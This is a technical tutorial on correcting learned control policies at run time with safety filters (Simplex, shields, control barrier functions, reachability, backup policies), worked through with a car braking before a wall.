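# Correcting a learned policy at inference time to satisfy safety constraints

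## What it means to correct a policy while it runs

A policy is a rule that takes a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. For a driving system, the state might include the car's position and speed, and the action might be an acceleration. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward it collects over time.

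A policy that earns high reward can still take dangerous actions. Run-time correction leaves the trained system, called the base policy, unchanged and adds a safety filter that checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out. If the action would make failure unavoidable, the filter changes it. Failure means reaching any state in the failure set, which the designer defines in advance as the states the system must never reach.

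### The loop

An ordinary control loop reads sensors, chooses an action and executes it. A filtered loop adds a filter between the choice and the execution. Sensors deliver the state, and the base policy proposes an action. The filter checks both and either passes the proposal on or substitutes a different action. The environment responds to the action the machine executes, even if the policy proposed another, and the next round starts from the resulting state.

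*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the filter as a function that takes a state and a desired input and returns an actual input. The actual input must keep the system within its safety constraints, and should stay as close to the desired input as those constraints allow. The function does not refer to the inner workings of the base policy, which could be a neural network, a hand-written controller or a person. If the filter is correct, the system stays safe whatever the base policy proposes.

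Engineers can also design a filter without knowing what task the robot will perform, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in their review, *The Safety Filter*. Separate teams can then work on performance and safety, and a single filter can serve many tasks.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is 12 m from a wall and moving straight towards it at 10 m/s. The car can brake at up to 5 m/s², but its policy, trained on a reward for fast progress, outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². In this example, the sensors are exact, the brakes act immediately and the wall doesn't move.

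With speed v and braking rate b, the stopping distance is v²/(2b), which here is 100/10 = 10 m, so the car has 2 m to spare. If it keeps accelerating as the policy commands, it hits the wall after about 1.14 seconds, at roughly 11 m/s. Full braking can prevent the crash only if it starts within about 0.17 seconds, because accelerating uses up the spare distance and lengthens the stopping distance at the same time. After that, no action can prevent the crash, even though the car won't reach the wall for almost another second.

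Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken any rule but is about to. A filter that only tests for contact with the wall would act too late. The filter instead has to test whether the proposed action keeps the car inside a safe set, a region where some choice of actions can avoid failure forever. If the action fails this test, the filter can switch to a backup policy, in this case a simple controller that brakes as hard as it can, or look for a milder change.

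### Why not train the policy to be safe?

Training for safety is the obvious alternative, and engineers do it. The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, in which every bad event carries a cost and the learner maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget c:

E[d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …] ≤ c

Here dₜ is the damage at step t, and E stands for the average over many runs. The trouble lies in the average. A policy can satisfy the inequality with a long record of clean runs and an occasional disaster. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that such formulations "can still permit rare but catastrophic failures" on individual trajectories. They put a stronger condition in its place, with F for the failure set and sₜ for the state at step t:

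Pr[sₜ ∉ F for all t] = 1

This condition applies to every trajectory. With probability one, the state never enters F, at any step of the run.

A toy problem shows how a hard cap on damage differs from a limit on expected damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent with two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, and going right ends the episode. Under a hard cap of five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly five units of damage. Under a limit of five on the expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Average reward and average damage are still five, but the damage varies widely between episodes. About a third of episodes, (5/6)^6, go over five units, and between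 2 and 3 percent, (5/6)^20, reach twenty or more.

In the same example, a policy that depends only on the current state cannot stay within the hard cap and still collect the reward, because the state is the same before the first step left and before the sixth. The controller also has to keep track of past damage. Castellano and colleagues give it one extra number, the remaining damage budget, which drops by one whenever damage occurs, and they prove that this much memory is enough. When the budget starts at zero, as it does for a car that must never hit a wall, the controller doesn't need the extra number.

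In principle, an expected-cost budget of zero rules out damage in every run that has any probability of happening, because damage is never negative and so cannot cancel out in the average. But it is hard to learn a policy that meets this budget. Castellano and colleagues note that common training methods for constrained problems typically satisfy the constraint only in the limit, after a possibly unbounded number of violations. A learner that comes close to zero expected cost still has a small failure rate, which produces failures over millions of decisions.

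Occasional failures are acceptable for some machines. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which may bump into things as long as it does so rarely enough. They contrast it with driving, where many dangerous events are improbable because they are extreme, so a statistical assessment tends to miss them.

The same rare events also make testing difficult. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles to show that an automated car is acceptably safe by road testing alone. Training data have similar gaps because edge cases are scarce and expensive to collect, and conditions can change after the data are recorded. In response, industrial guidance has moved towards supervision at run time. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles,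 calls for logic that supervises and limits the learned component, possibly with a backup function that contains no AI.

Another reason to use a filter is that sometimes nobody can retrain the policy. The developer may have bought it from a supplier or frozen it after an expensive approval process, or the policy may be a human being. In May 2016, over Arizona, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this case, in which the collision system acts as the filter and the pilot takes the place of the learned policy.

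They also stress that verifying the filter gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time the controller changes. This may be the strongest argument for using a filter with a neural network that its developers retrain every few weeks.

Safety training is still useful. Hobbs and colleagues say that a run-time mechanism does not replace some confidence in the main controller. Hess and colleagues warn that, for a complicated and uncertain system, proving a safe set correct can take about as much effort as the controller validation that the filter was supposed to make unnecessary. The case for filtering is good when the safety requirement is much simpler than the task, as stopping before a wall is simpler than driving across a city.

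### Where the idea came from

Engineers were putting safeguards around untrusted controllers long before neural networks became a concern. In the 1990s, they were worried about software upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty replacement could halt production or cause greater harm. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority result. However, copies share their design errors, and voting made upgrades difficult because a new version had no effect until it ran on a majority of the machines, at which point a bug in it would bring the system down.

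In the Simplex architecture, a new, complex controller runs the plant, and a simple, trusted one can take over. The two can give different outputs as long as both meet the safety requirements. All of the complex controller's communication with the rest of the system passes through the trusted unit, which can therefore cut it off. Its developers demonstrated the architecture by using a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum (a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving). They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked into the application code. The developers reported that these changes could improve the control but could not make it worse.

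In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha later used a sorting program to explain the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity". Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting routine correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified component lets it rearrange the list without adding, deleting or altering items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast routine gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. This works because checking the order takes a single pass, which is much easier than sorting.

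Control is harder than sorting in that often nobody can say whether a steering command is correct. Under Sha's rule, the monitor therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a condition that the simple controller can handle. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. It has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, and the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

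Control theorists were meanwhile developing mathematical methods for keeping systems safe. Hsu and colleagues trace one line of this work to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. A safety problem has the same form if we treat the disturbances as a pursuer trying to push the system into failure. Control barrier functions, which Wieland and colleagues introduced and Ames and colleagues refined, limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. Predictive filters simulate the system some way ahead and accept an action only if a safe continuation exists.

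Shielding came to reinforcement learning from computer scientists who prove programs correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a safety filter, called a shield, from a finite model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or never happen. The shield can either restrict the learner to safe actions before it chooses or replace unsafe actions after it chooses. The second method also works on a policy that has finished learning, and the policy needs no information about the shield. Building a shield used to take specialist knowledge, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that, for small grid-world environments, generates the formal model with one function call and computes the shield once, before training starts.

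These communities overlapped less than one would expect, and Hsu and colleagues complain that ideas have been reinvented under similar names. "Run-time assurance", "shield" and "safety filter" often describe much the same loop.

Language models are the most recent policies to be corrected while they run. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that work on guardrails for these models has developed largely apart from robotics and has often rediscovered what roboticists had formalised decades earlier. They note that training a model on human preferences gives statistical assurance but no formal guarantee, which is the expected-cost problem in another setting. Their own system pairs a base model with an observer that checks each candidate reply and can block it, request another or redirect the conversation,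 but they do not claim a guarantee for it either. A sensor can measure a car's distance from a wall, but not whether a conversation is drifting towards harm.

### Soundness, incentives and disagreement

The car's 2 m of spare distance leads to three questions, and they apply to any filtered policy.

Any guarantee that a correction is safe depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings, and somebody has to check that model. The 10 m stopping distance, for example, assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m, so the filter may still compute a safe margin when the car can no longer stop in time.

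Correcting a policy during training can weaken its incentive to choose safe actions itself. Suppose the car trains with the filter on, and the filter replaces the policy's command to accelerate with braking. If the learning algorithm credits the outcome of braking to the acceleration command, the policy gets no training signal to stop issuing that command. Alshiekh and colleagues recognized this in their own design and accepted it, on the condition that the shield stays in place after training. Penalizing each override might or might not teach the policy to issue safer commands.

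A policy that does not account for the filter can steer towards the wall at every step while the filter steers back. Oh and colleagues describe the resulting oscillation, known as chattering, as a recognised drawback of filtering in control systems. It may make the ride uncomfortable even if the car never touches the wall.

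## Finding the states from which failure can still be avoided

As the car example showed, a filter that tests only for contact with the wall acts too late, and looking one step ahead barely helps. Suppose the car is 1 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. If the filter runs 20 times a second and the car coasts, it will be 0.5 m from the wall at the next check. That is outside the failure set, so the filter would let the car coast. But even if the car brakes fully from 1 m away, it hits the wall about a tenth of a second later at 9.5 m/s.

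The last chance to prevent this crash came 9 m earlier, at the car's stopping distance of 10 m. Hess and colleagues call situations like this one "potential collision states", where the system has not yet failed but no choice of actions can guarantee that it will avoid failure. A filter has to keep the system out of these states too, which requires identifying them.

### Safe sets and safe actions

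Let the state be s, the action a and the disturbance w, which covers influences the controller does not choose, such as wind or worn brakes. A model f gives the next state, f(s, a, w). A set of states Ω is controlled invariant if every state in Ω has at least one action that keeps the next state in Ω for every disturbance the model allows. A system that starts in Ω therefore stays there if the controller picks such an action at every step. If Ω also shares no states with the failure set F, it is a safe set.

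The set of all states outside F is usually not a safe set, because it includes the car 1 m from the wall. The set of states in which the car is parked is safe but useless, and Hsu and colleagues remark that customers may return a robot that stays safe by never moving.

Merging two safe sets gives another safe set, because each state keeps the action that worked in its original set. Merging all safe sets gives the largest one, Ω*. Oh and colleagues define an action as safe in a given state if every state it could lead to next lies in Ω*. Every action may be safe when the car is far from the wall, but full braking may be the only safe action left at the edge of Ω*.

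In principle, we can find Ω* by elimination. We start with every state outside F and delete those from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state. These deletions may leave other states without a safe action, so we repeat the process until there are no more states to delete. Solving on a grid and solving a game on a finite model are both versions of this procedure.

### Deriving a certificate by hand

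A certificate is a function h of the state for which the states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate replaces a question about every possible future with a condition that engineers can check one state at a time. If h is smooth and its gradient is not zero at the edge of the set, the condition, given by Nagumo's theorem, is that at every state where h = 0, some available action keeps h from decreasing. The condition applies only at the edge because a system that moves continuously must cross the edge to leave the set.

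For the car, let d be the distance to the wall, and count d < 0 as a crash. The obvious guess, h = d, fails the test. If the car reaches d = 0 at 10 m/s, h falls at 10 m/s however hard it brakes. The certificate has to allow for the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

At d = 12 m and v = 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², this gives h = 12 − 10 = 2. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so

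dh/dt = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b)

Full braking means a = −b, which makes the right-hand side zero, so h stays at 2 and the car stops 2 m from the wall. If the car coasts instead, h falls at 10 m/s. If the car follows the base policy's command to accelerate at 1 m/s², h falls at 12 m/s and reaches zero after about 0.17 seconds, which is the deadline for braking that we found earlier.

At 1 m from the wall, h is −9. No action can raise h while the car moves forward, because the car cannot brake harder than b. The states with h ≥ 0 are therefore the largest safe set for this model. Hess and colleagues derive the same set for the same braking limit.

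Deriving a safe set by hand requires equations of motion, actuator limits and a failure set simple enough to write down. The resulting formula can be evaluated by a filter almost instantly, but deriving it takes an engineer's time, and for many systems nobody knows a suitable formula. Wang and colleagues note that analytical constructions exist for systems with special structure, but that limits on the controls complicate them. Sum-of-squares programming automates part of the work by searching for a polynomial certificate of a chosen degree. According to Hess and colleagues, this method typically requires dynamics that are polynomial in the state and linear in the action. They also report that hand-crafted certificates rarely come close to the largest safe set.

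Wang and colleagues' main example shows how quickly the algebra gets difficult. A car drives around a track, and its state has five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The car has to keep moving at 0.1 m/s or more, so it can't make itself safe by stopping. Whether a state is safe depends on whether the car can get round every bend ahead.

### Solving a Hamilton-Jacobi problem on a grid

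Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set numerically. The engineer supplies a model of the system, limits on the actions and disturbances, and a margin function g(s), usually the signed distance to the failure set, which is negative inside the set. The computation produces a value V(s), the smallest margin the system will ever have starting from s if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. Failure is avoidable from s when V(s) ≥ 0.

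The software lays a grid over the state space and sets V = g at every point. It then updates each point repeatedly:

V(s) ← min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }

The formula evaluates each action under its worst disturbance, then selects the action with the best worst case. Because of the outer minimum, a good future cannot cancel out a current failure. Negative values spread backwards from the failure set, first to states where a crash is unavoidable within one step and then to states further away. Once the values stop changing, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, and the maximising actions give a backup policy.

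*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One aircraft is the controller, and the calculation treats the other as an opponent that is trying to get too close and can respond to the controller's choice at every instant. Wind cannot respond this way, but a gust could still happen to be the worst possible one for the chosen action, so the guarantee has to cover that case.

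If g is the distance to the wall, V for the braking car equals the certificate h, because full braking maximizes the smallest future distance. Computing V on the grid would give the same values as the formula, apart from numerical error. If the disturbance can weaken the brakes to 4 m/s², as on the wet road mentioned earlier, V at 12 m and 10 m/s drops from 2 to −0.5, so the state is no longer safe.

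The memory required depends on the size of the grid, which has Mⁿ points when each of n variables has M points. The table assumes 100 points per variable and four bytes for each stored value.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 MB |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 40 GB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 TB |

The usual model of a quadcopter has twelve variables, so a grid over them would need 10²⁴ points. A coarser grid takes less computation but is less accurate, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that an exact answer would require infinitely fine steps in space and time.

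*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables, with even small problems taking seconds to minutes to solve. This is a problem for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, because each new obstacle changes the failure set and requires a new solution. Engineers have therefore usually computed the solution in advance.

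Faster hardware has relaxed this restriction for small systems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, using 51 points per variable. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51. A filter could then update its safe set as the wind or road surface changes, but they leave to future work a comparison with a filter that uses a precomputed set. The exponential growth remains, and they recommend other methods above four variables. The fast grids are also coarse. On 60 m of road, 31 points are 2 m apart, which is the car's entire margin at 12 m.

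Engineers can sometimes split a large system into smaller ones, or train a neural network to approximate V without a grid, though the network's output does not carry the same guarantee.

### Solving a game on a finite model

Shield synthesis applies the elimination procedure to a finite model. Its inputs are a list of states, the actions and environmental responses that lead from one state to another, and a specification in temporal logic. A simple specification, from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is □¬collide, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". Temporal logic also has operators for "next" and "until", so it can express rules about order, such as staying out of a crossing until the gate opens.

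Rules like this depend on what has already happened, so the synthesis software translates the specification into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the relevant history, as the remaining damage budget did in the earlier toy problem. It then combines the automaton with the model of the environment to form a game. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines this game formally. The controller wins from a state if it can obey the specification forever, however the environment responds. For each winning state, the shield lists the actions that keep the controller in winning states.

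A coarse version of the car example illustrates the procedure. The distance to the wall is a whole number of cells, and the speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the car changes its speed by −1, 0 or 1, then moves forward at the new speed. It crashes if that speed exceeds the number of cells left. The wall is fixed, so the environment has no moves of its own.

1. In the first pass, the software deletes the states in which even braking causes an immediate crash. These are speed 3 with 0 or 1 cells left, and speed 2 with 0 cells left.
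2. In the second pass, it deletes speed 3 with 2 cells left. Braking there leads to speed 2 with 0 cells left, which the first pass removed.
3. The third pass finds nothing to delete, so the remaining states form the largest safe set.

The car needs at least 3 cells left at speed 3 and at least 1 at speed 2. Checking only the next state would miss the state deleted in the second pass, because the crash comes one step later. The shield can now list the safe actions. At speed 2 with 6 cells left, the car may brake, hold its speed or accelerate. With 5 cells left, accelerating would take it to speed 3 with 2 cells left, so the shield allows it only to brake or hold its speed.

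Each pass removes at least one state or ends the search, so the computation always finishes, and at run time the filter only looks up a table. But every extra variable multiplies the number of states, as it does on a grid, and the automaton multiplies it again. Someone also has to build the model, and Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. The guarantee holds for the real machine only if the model includes everything the machine can do. If braking sometimes slows a real car by half a cell per step less than the model assumes, the table may permit a crash.

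Recorded data can partly replace a missing model. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate a set within which some policy can keep the system for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, and they allow for statistical error at each stage of the calculation. Their confidence bound applies to a set chosen before looking at the data, but their search uses the data to choose the set, so they treat the result as a candidate that needs separate certification. Even a certified set gives a weaker guarantee than a safe set. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying inside for 100 consecutive periods of N steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

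### Simulating a backup policy

Many robots have too many variables for a grid, but their engineers know a manoeuvre that usually makes them safe, such as braking or hovering. The filter can then test one state at a time by simulating the manoeuvre from there, without needing a description of the whole safe set.

The inputs are a simulator, a backup policy, a time horizon T and a small terminal set in which the backup policy can keep the system forever. For the car, this set can be all states in which it has stopped short of the wall. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the recoverable set as the states from which the backup policy avoids failure for time T and ends in the terminal set. This larger set is also safe. The filter doesn't have to store it, because it can check whether a state belongs by simulating the backup policy from that state.

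Full braking from 10 m/s takes 2 seconds, so the car at 12 m passes if T is at least 2 seconds. If T is 1.5 seconds, the test rejects every speed above 7.5 m/s, even with a kilometre of clear road ahead. Hess and colleagues find the same speed limit for a predictive filter with a 1.5-second horizon, although their filter optimises the stopping manoeuvre each time instead of using a fixed one. A longer horizon enlarges the set but makes each simulation longer.

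A suitable terminal set is often easy to find. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) suggests using a small region around an equilibrium where a simple controller can keep the machine. If that region is too small, *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) describes a way to compute a larger region together with its controller before the machine runs.

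Simulating one trajectory takes far less computation than filling a grid, but the recoverable set is usually smaller than Ω*, by an amount that depends on the backup policy. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) compares such sets with the results of Hamilton-Jacobi and sum-of-squares methods. With a good backup policy, the sets come close to Ω* in many practical problems.

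A backup policy that only brakes is a poor choice for avoiding a narrow obstacle. At 20 m/s, our car needs 40 m to stop. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it can move 1.5 m to one side in about 0.8 seconds, while travelling roughly 15 m forward. Between 15 and 40 m from the obstacle, the car could swerve around it, but the state fails the test because the simulated braking ends in a crash. Kim and colleagues note that a filter can also be too cautious because the test concerns the backup policy, not the base policy. The filter may therefore override a base policy that was already steering safely around the obstacle.

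A single simulation also covers only one possible future. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, compute upper and lower bounds on every state variable over time that contain every trajectory the assumed disturbances could produce. This takes about twice as much computation as one ordinary simulation. They use the bounds to check candidate control sequences for a racing car, which reduces safety violations in simulation by more than 99 percent. Their theorem guarantees safety for a fixed horizon. To extend the guarantee further, the bounds must also end inside a safe set. Otherwise the car could finish the checked period in a state like the one 1 m from the wall.

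### Caution and missing hazards

Each of these methods can keep the car off the wall if its model is right, but the resulting filters interrupt the base policy at different times. At 30 m/s, the largest safe set for braking at 5 m/s² requires 90 m of clear road, while a set that assumes 4 m/s² requires 112.5 m. If the car is 100 m from the wall on a dry road, a filter based on the second set raises a false alarm, intervening when the car could still safely continue for a moment.

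A least-restrictive filter uses Ω* and so avoids false alarms, but only relative to its model. It lets the car approach until, according to the model, full braking is barely enough, which leaves no room for model error. A smaller set leaves some room but causes more interventions. Too many interventions can keep the machine from doing its job. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype automated cars that took the motorway exit after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic.

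A larger safe set does not help with a hazard that the specification omits. The car's certificate includes only the car's speed and its distance to a wall, so the filter will brake at full force even if a lorry close behind cannot stop in time. Hess and colleagues stress that engineers must identify the hazards and define the intended operating conditions before they design the filter, and that they cannot list every situation in advance in open environments such as road traffic.

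Including the lorry adds at least two variables, its distance and its speed. At 100 points per variable, the grid grows from 10⁴ to 10⁸ points. The safe set also changes, because full braking was always the safest action when only the wall mattered but can now cause a collision.

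## Choosing how to change an unsafe action

A filter can use a safe set to test a proposed action, but it also needs a rule for what to do when the action fails the test. For example, the car 12 m from the wall could brake as hard as possible at the last moment, or start earlier and brake more gently.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts the options into three groups. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, replacement swaps an unsafe choice for some safe action, and projection swaps it for the closest safe action. All three need a model that distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. Predictive filters also look for the closest safe action, but they do so by planning a whole trajectory. This changes the computing time and the behaviour enough to treat them separately.

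### Masking forbidden actions

Masking suits a policy that chooses from a short list and gives each option a probability. Let S(s, a) be 1 if the shield allows action a in state s, and 0 if it does not. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, define the masked policy as

π_S(a|s) = π(a|s) S(s, a) / Z, where Z = Σ π(a′|s) S(s, a′)

The mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero. Dividing by Z, the total probability of the allowed actions, makes the remaining probabilities add up to one.

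In the coarse car model from the previous section, the shield forbids accelerating at speed 2 with 5 cells left. Suppose the policy accelerates there with probability 0.7, holds its speed with probability 0.2 and brakes with probability 0.1. Then Z is 0.3, and the masked policy holds its speed with probability 2/3 and brakes with probability 1/3. Holding is still twice as likely as braking, but that ratio may mean little, because a policy that usually accelerates here has had few chances to learn which of the other two actions is better.

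Applying a mask takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the policy's probabilities, so it can't be used on a human pilot or on a purchased controller that outputs only a command. If the shield forbids every action, Z is zero and the formula is undefined, so Shperberg and colleagues hand control to a default policy.

Shperberg and colleagues also show how to build a mask without a model. Their agents record each catastrophic pair of state and action in a shared table, and no agent may repeat it. This gives a much weaker guarantee than a shield computed in advance, because every mistake can still happen once. The agents also need to know which action was the mistake. If the car crashes after braking from 1 m away, an earlier action was to blame. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives this information, for example from a simulator or an accident investigation.

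### Switching to a backup policy

A switching filter lets the base policy choose and then tests the choice. With the value function V from the previous section, the rule is:

- execute the proposed action a_π if min over w of V(f(s, a_π, w)) ≥ 0
- otherwise execute the backup policy's action

A filter without V can instead simulate one step of the proposed action and then run the backup-policy test from the previous section.

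The safety guarantee works by induction. The filter accepts an action only if the backup policy could still keep the machine safe afterwards, so if the filter rejects the next action, it can use that backup policy instead. Hsu and colleagues point out that the filter may never have to use the backup policy, as long as it keeps it available. The argument requires a safe starting state and a correct model.

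Suppose the car's filter runs every 0.1 seconds. The car is at 12 m, moving at 10 m/s, and the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s².

1. After one step of this command, the car would be at d = 10.995 m and v = 10.1 m/s. Its stopping distance would be 10.1²/10 = 10.201 m, leaving 0.79 m to spare, so the filter accepts the command.
2. After a second step, the car would be at 9.98 m and 10.2 m/s, with a stopping distance of 10.404 m. The filter rejects the command and brakes at the full 5 m/s².

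The acceleration therefore jumps from +1 to −5 m/s² within a tenth of a second, and it can jump back. After 0.8 seconds of braking, the car has slowed to 6.1 m/s, and one more step of acceleration would use only 0.74 m of the margin. If the policy still commands +1, the filter allows it for one step and then brakes hard again.

The quality of the backup policy matters as much as the test for unsafe actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if it would load a power line beyond 98 percent of its limit. In 20 simulated episodes with a line outage on a small grid, the policy lasted an average of 50 of 200 steps without the shield and 158 with it. However, the peak load with the shield still averaged 114 percent of the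 limit. Doing nothing is a poor backup when an outage has already overloaded another line.

A two-level policy with the same kind of shield lasted all 200 steps. The shield intervened 0.25 times per episode, compared with 23.6 for the simpler policy, so the result was probably due mostly to the better policy. On a much larger grid, even the unshielded policy lasted all 200 steps. The paper is weak evidence because it is an unfinished draft with placeholder figures and describes the shield inconsistently.

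### Projecting onto the safe actions

A projection filter changes the command by as little as possible. With a control barrier function h, it solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖a − a_π‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constraint limits how fast h may fall. Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate. If h always falls at the fastest permitted rate, it equals h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. The constant α, in units of 1/s, sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe set.

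If the action a enters the equations of motion linearly, the constraint is linear in a and the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues note in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) that such controllers have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

For the car, h = d − v²/(2b) and dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). Putting these into the constraint and solving for a gives

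a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 12 m and 10 m/s, h is 2. With α = 1 per second, the upper limit on acceleration is 5 × (2/10 − 1) = −4 m/s². The allowed action closest to the commanded +1 m/s² is therefore −4 m/s², so the filter brakes firmly and immediately. At 30 m and the same speed, h is 20 and the limit is +5 m/s², so the command passes unchanged.

The next table shows how the bound depends on α when the car is moving at 10 m/s.

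| α (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 12 m | Distance below which the filter reduces a command of +1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.5 m/s² | 34 m |
| 1 | −4 m/s² | 22 m |
| 2 | −3 m/s² | 16 m |
| 6 | +1 m/s² | 12 m |
| 10 | +5 m/s² | 11.2 m |

At α = 0, the car would have to brake fully at any distance, because only full braking keeps h from falling. A very large α gives the condition in Nagumo's theorem, which restricts the car only at the edge of the safe set. Ames and colleagues warn that controllers based on that condition are discontinuous and may chatter.

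α also has an upper limit in a digital filter, because the machine holds each action for a whole time step Δt. Hsu and colleagues require α to be less than 1/Δt, or 10 per second for a step of 0.1 seconds. At that limit, h could fall to zero within one step, almost exactly as the switching filter allows. Both filters would then first override the car's command about 11.2 m from the wall.

The difference between early and late intervention is clearer when the car starts at 22 m, where the filter with α = 1 begins to act. If the policy keeps commanding +1, this filter gradually turns the acceleration into braking, which peaks at just under 3.8 m/s². The switching filter lets the car speed up to 10.9 m/s and then brakes at 5 m/s².

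Early intervention also leaves some room for error. On the wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the projection filter would still stop the car, because it never needs to brake harder than 3.8 m/s². With the switching filter, the car would crash. A car already 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s would hit it with either filter.

A low α makes the filter block more actions that are safe. At 20 m, for example, accelerating for another tenth of a second is safe, but the filter with α = 1 forbids it. A low α could also stop a robot from going through a narrow gap that it could have passed safely.

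### Barrier functions on cars and robots

Projection works only if the action can affect dh/dt, which is another reason the car's h needs its stopping-distance term. That term also guarantees that the car's quadratic program has a solution anywhere in the safe set, because the bound is never below −b when h ≥ 0.

Ames and colleagues found that braking limits mattered when they simulated adaptive cruise control. The car had to keep a gap in metres of at least 1.8 times its speed in metres per second. Their first certificate was the gap minus this minimum. With it, the car kept the required gap only by accelerating and braking beyond the intended limit of a quarter of gravitational acceleration. They then derived a certificate that includes the braking needed to restore the gap. With this one, the car braked earlier and satisfied both the gap requirement and the acceleration limit. For lane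 keeping, they used a certificate of the same form as our car's, with the remaining sideways room in place of d.

The output of the quadratic program provably changes continuously with the state, which rules out sudden jumps. But the proof does not cover the version with limits on the actions, and every real machine has such limits.

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) apply projection to a seven-joint robot arm and a 19-joint humanoid. The filter enforces limits on joint position, speed and torque, and stops the robot from hitting itself. On the humanoid, the policy runs 40 times a second and the controller 400 times. Each controller cycle takes about 0.35 milliseconds, under 15 percent of the available time.

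When the arm started in a posture it had not started from in training, the unfiltered policy drove it past a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits. In normal operation, the filter made no measurable difference to the arm's movements.

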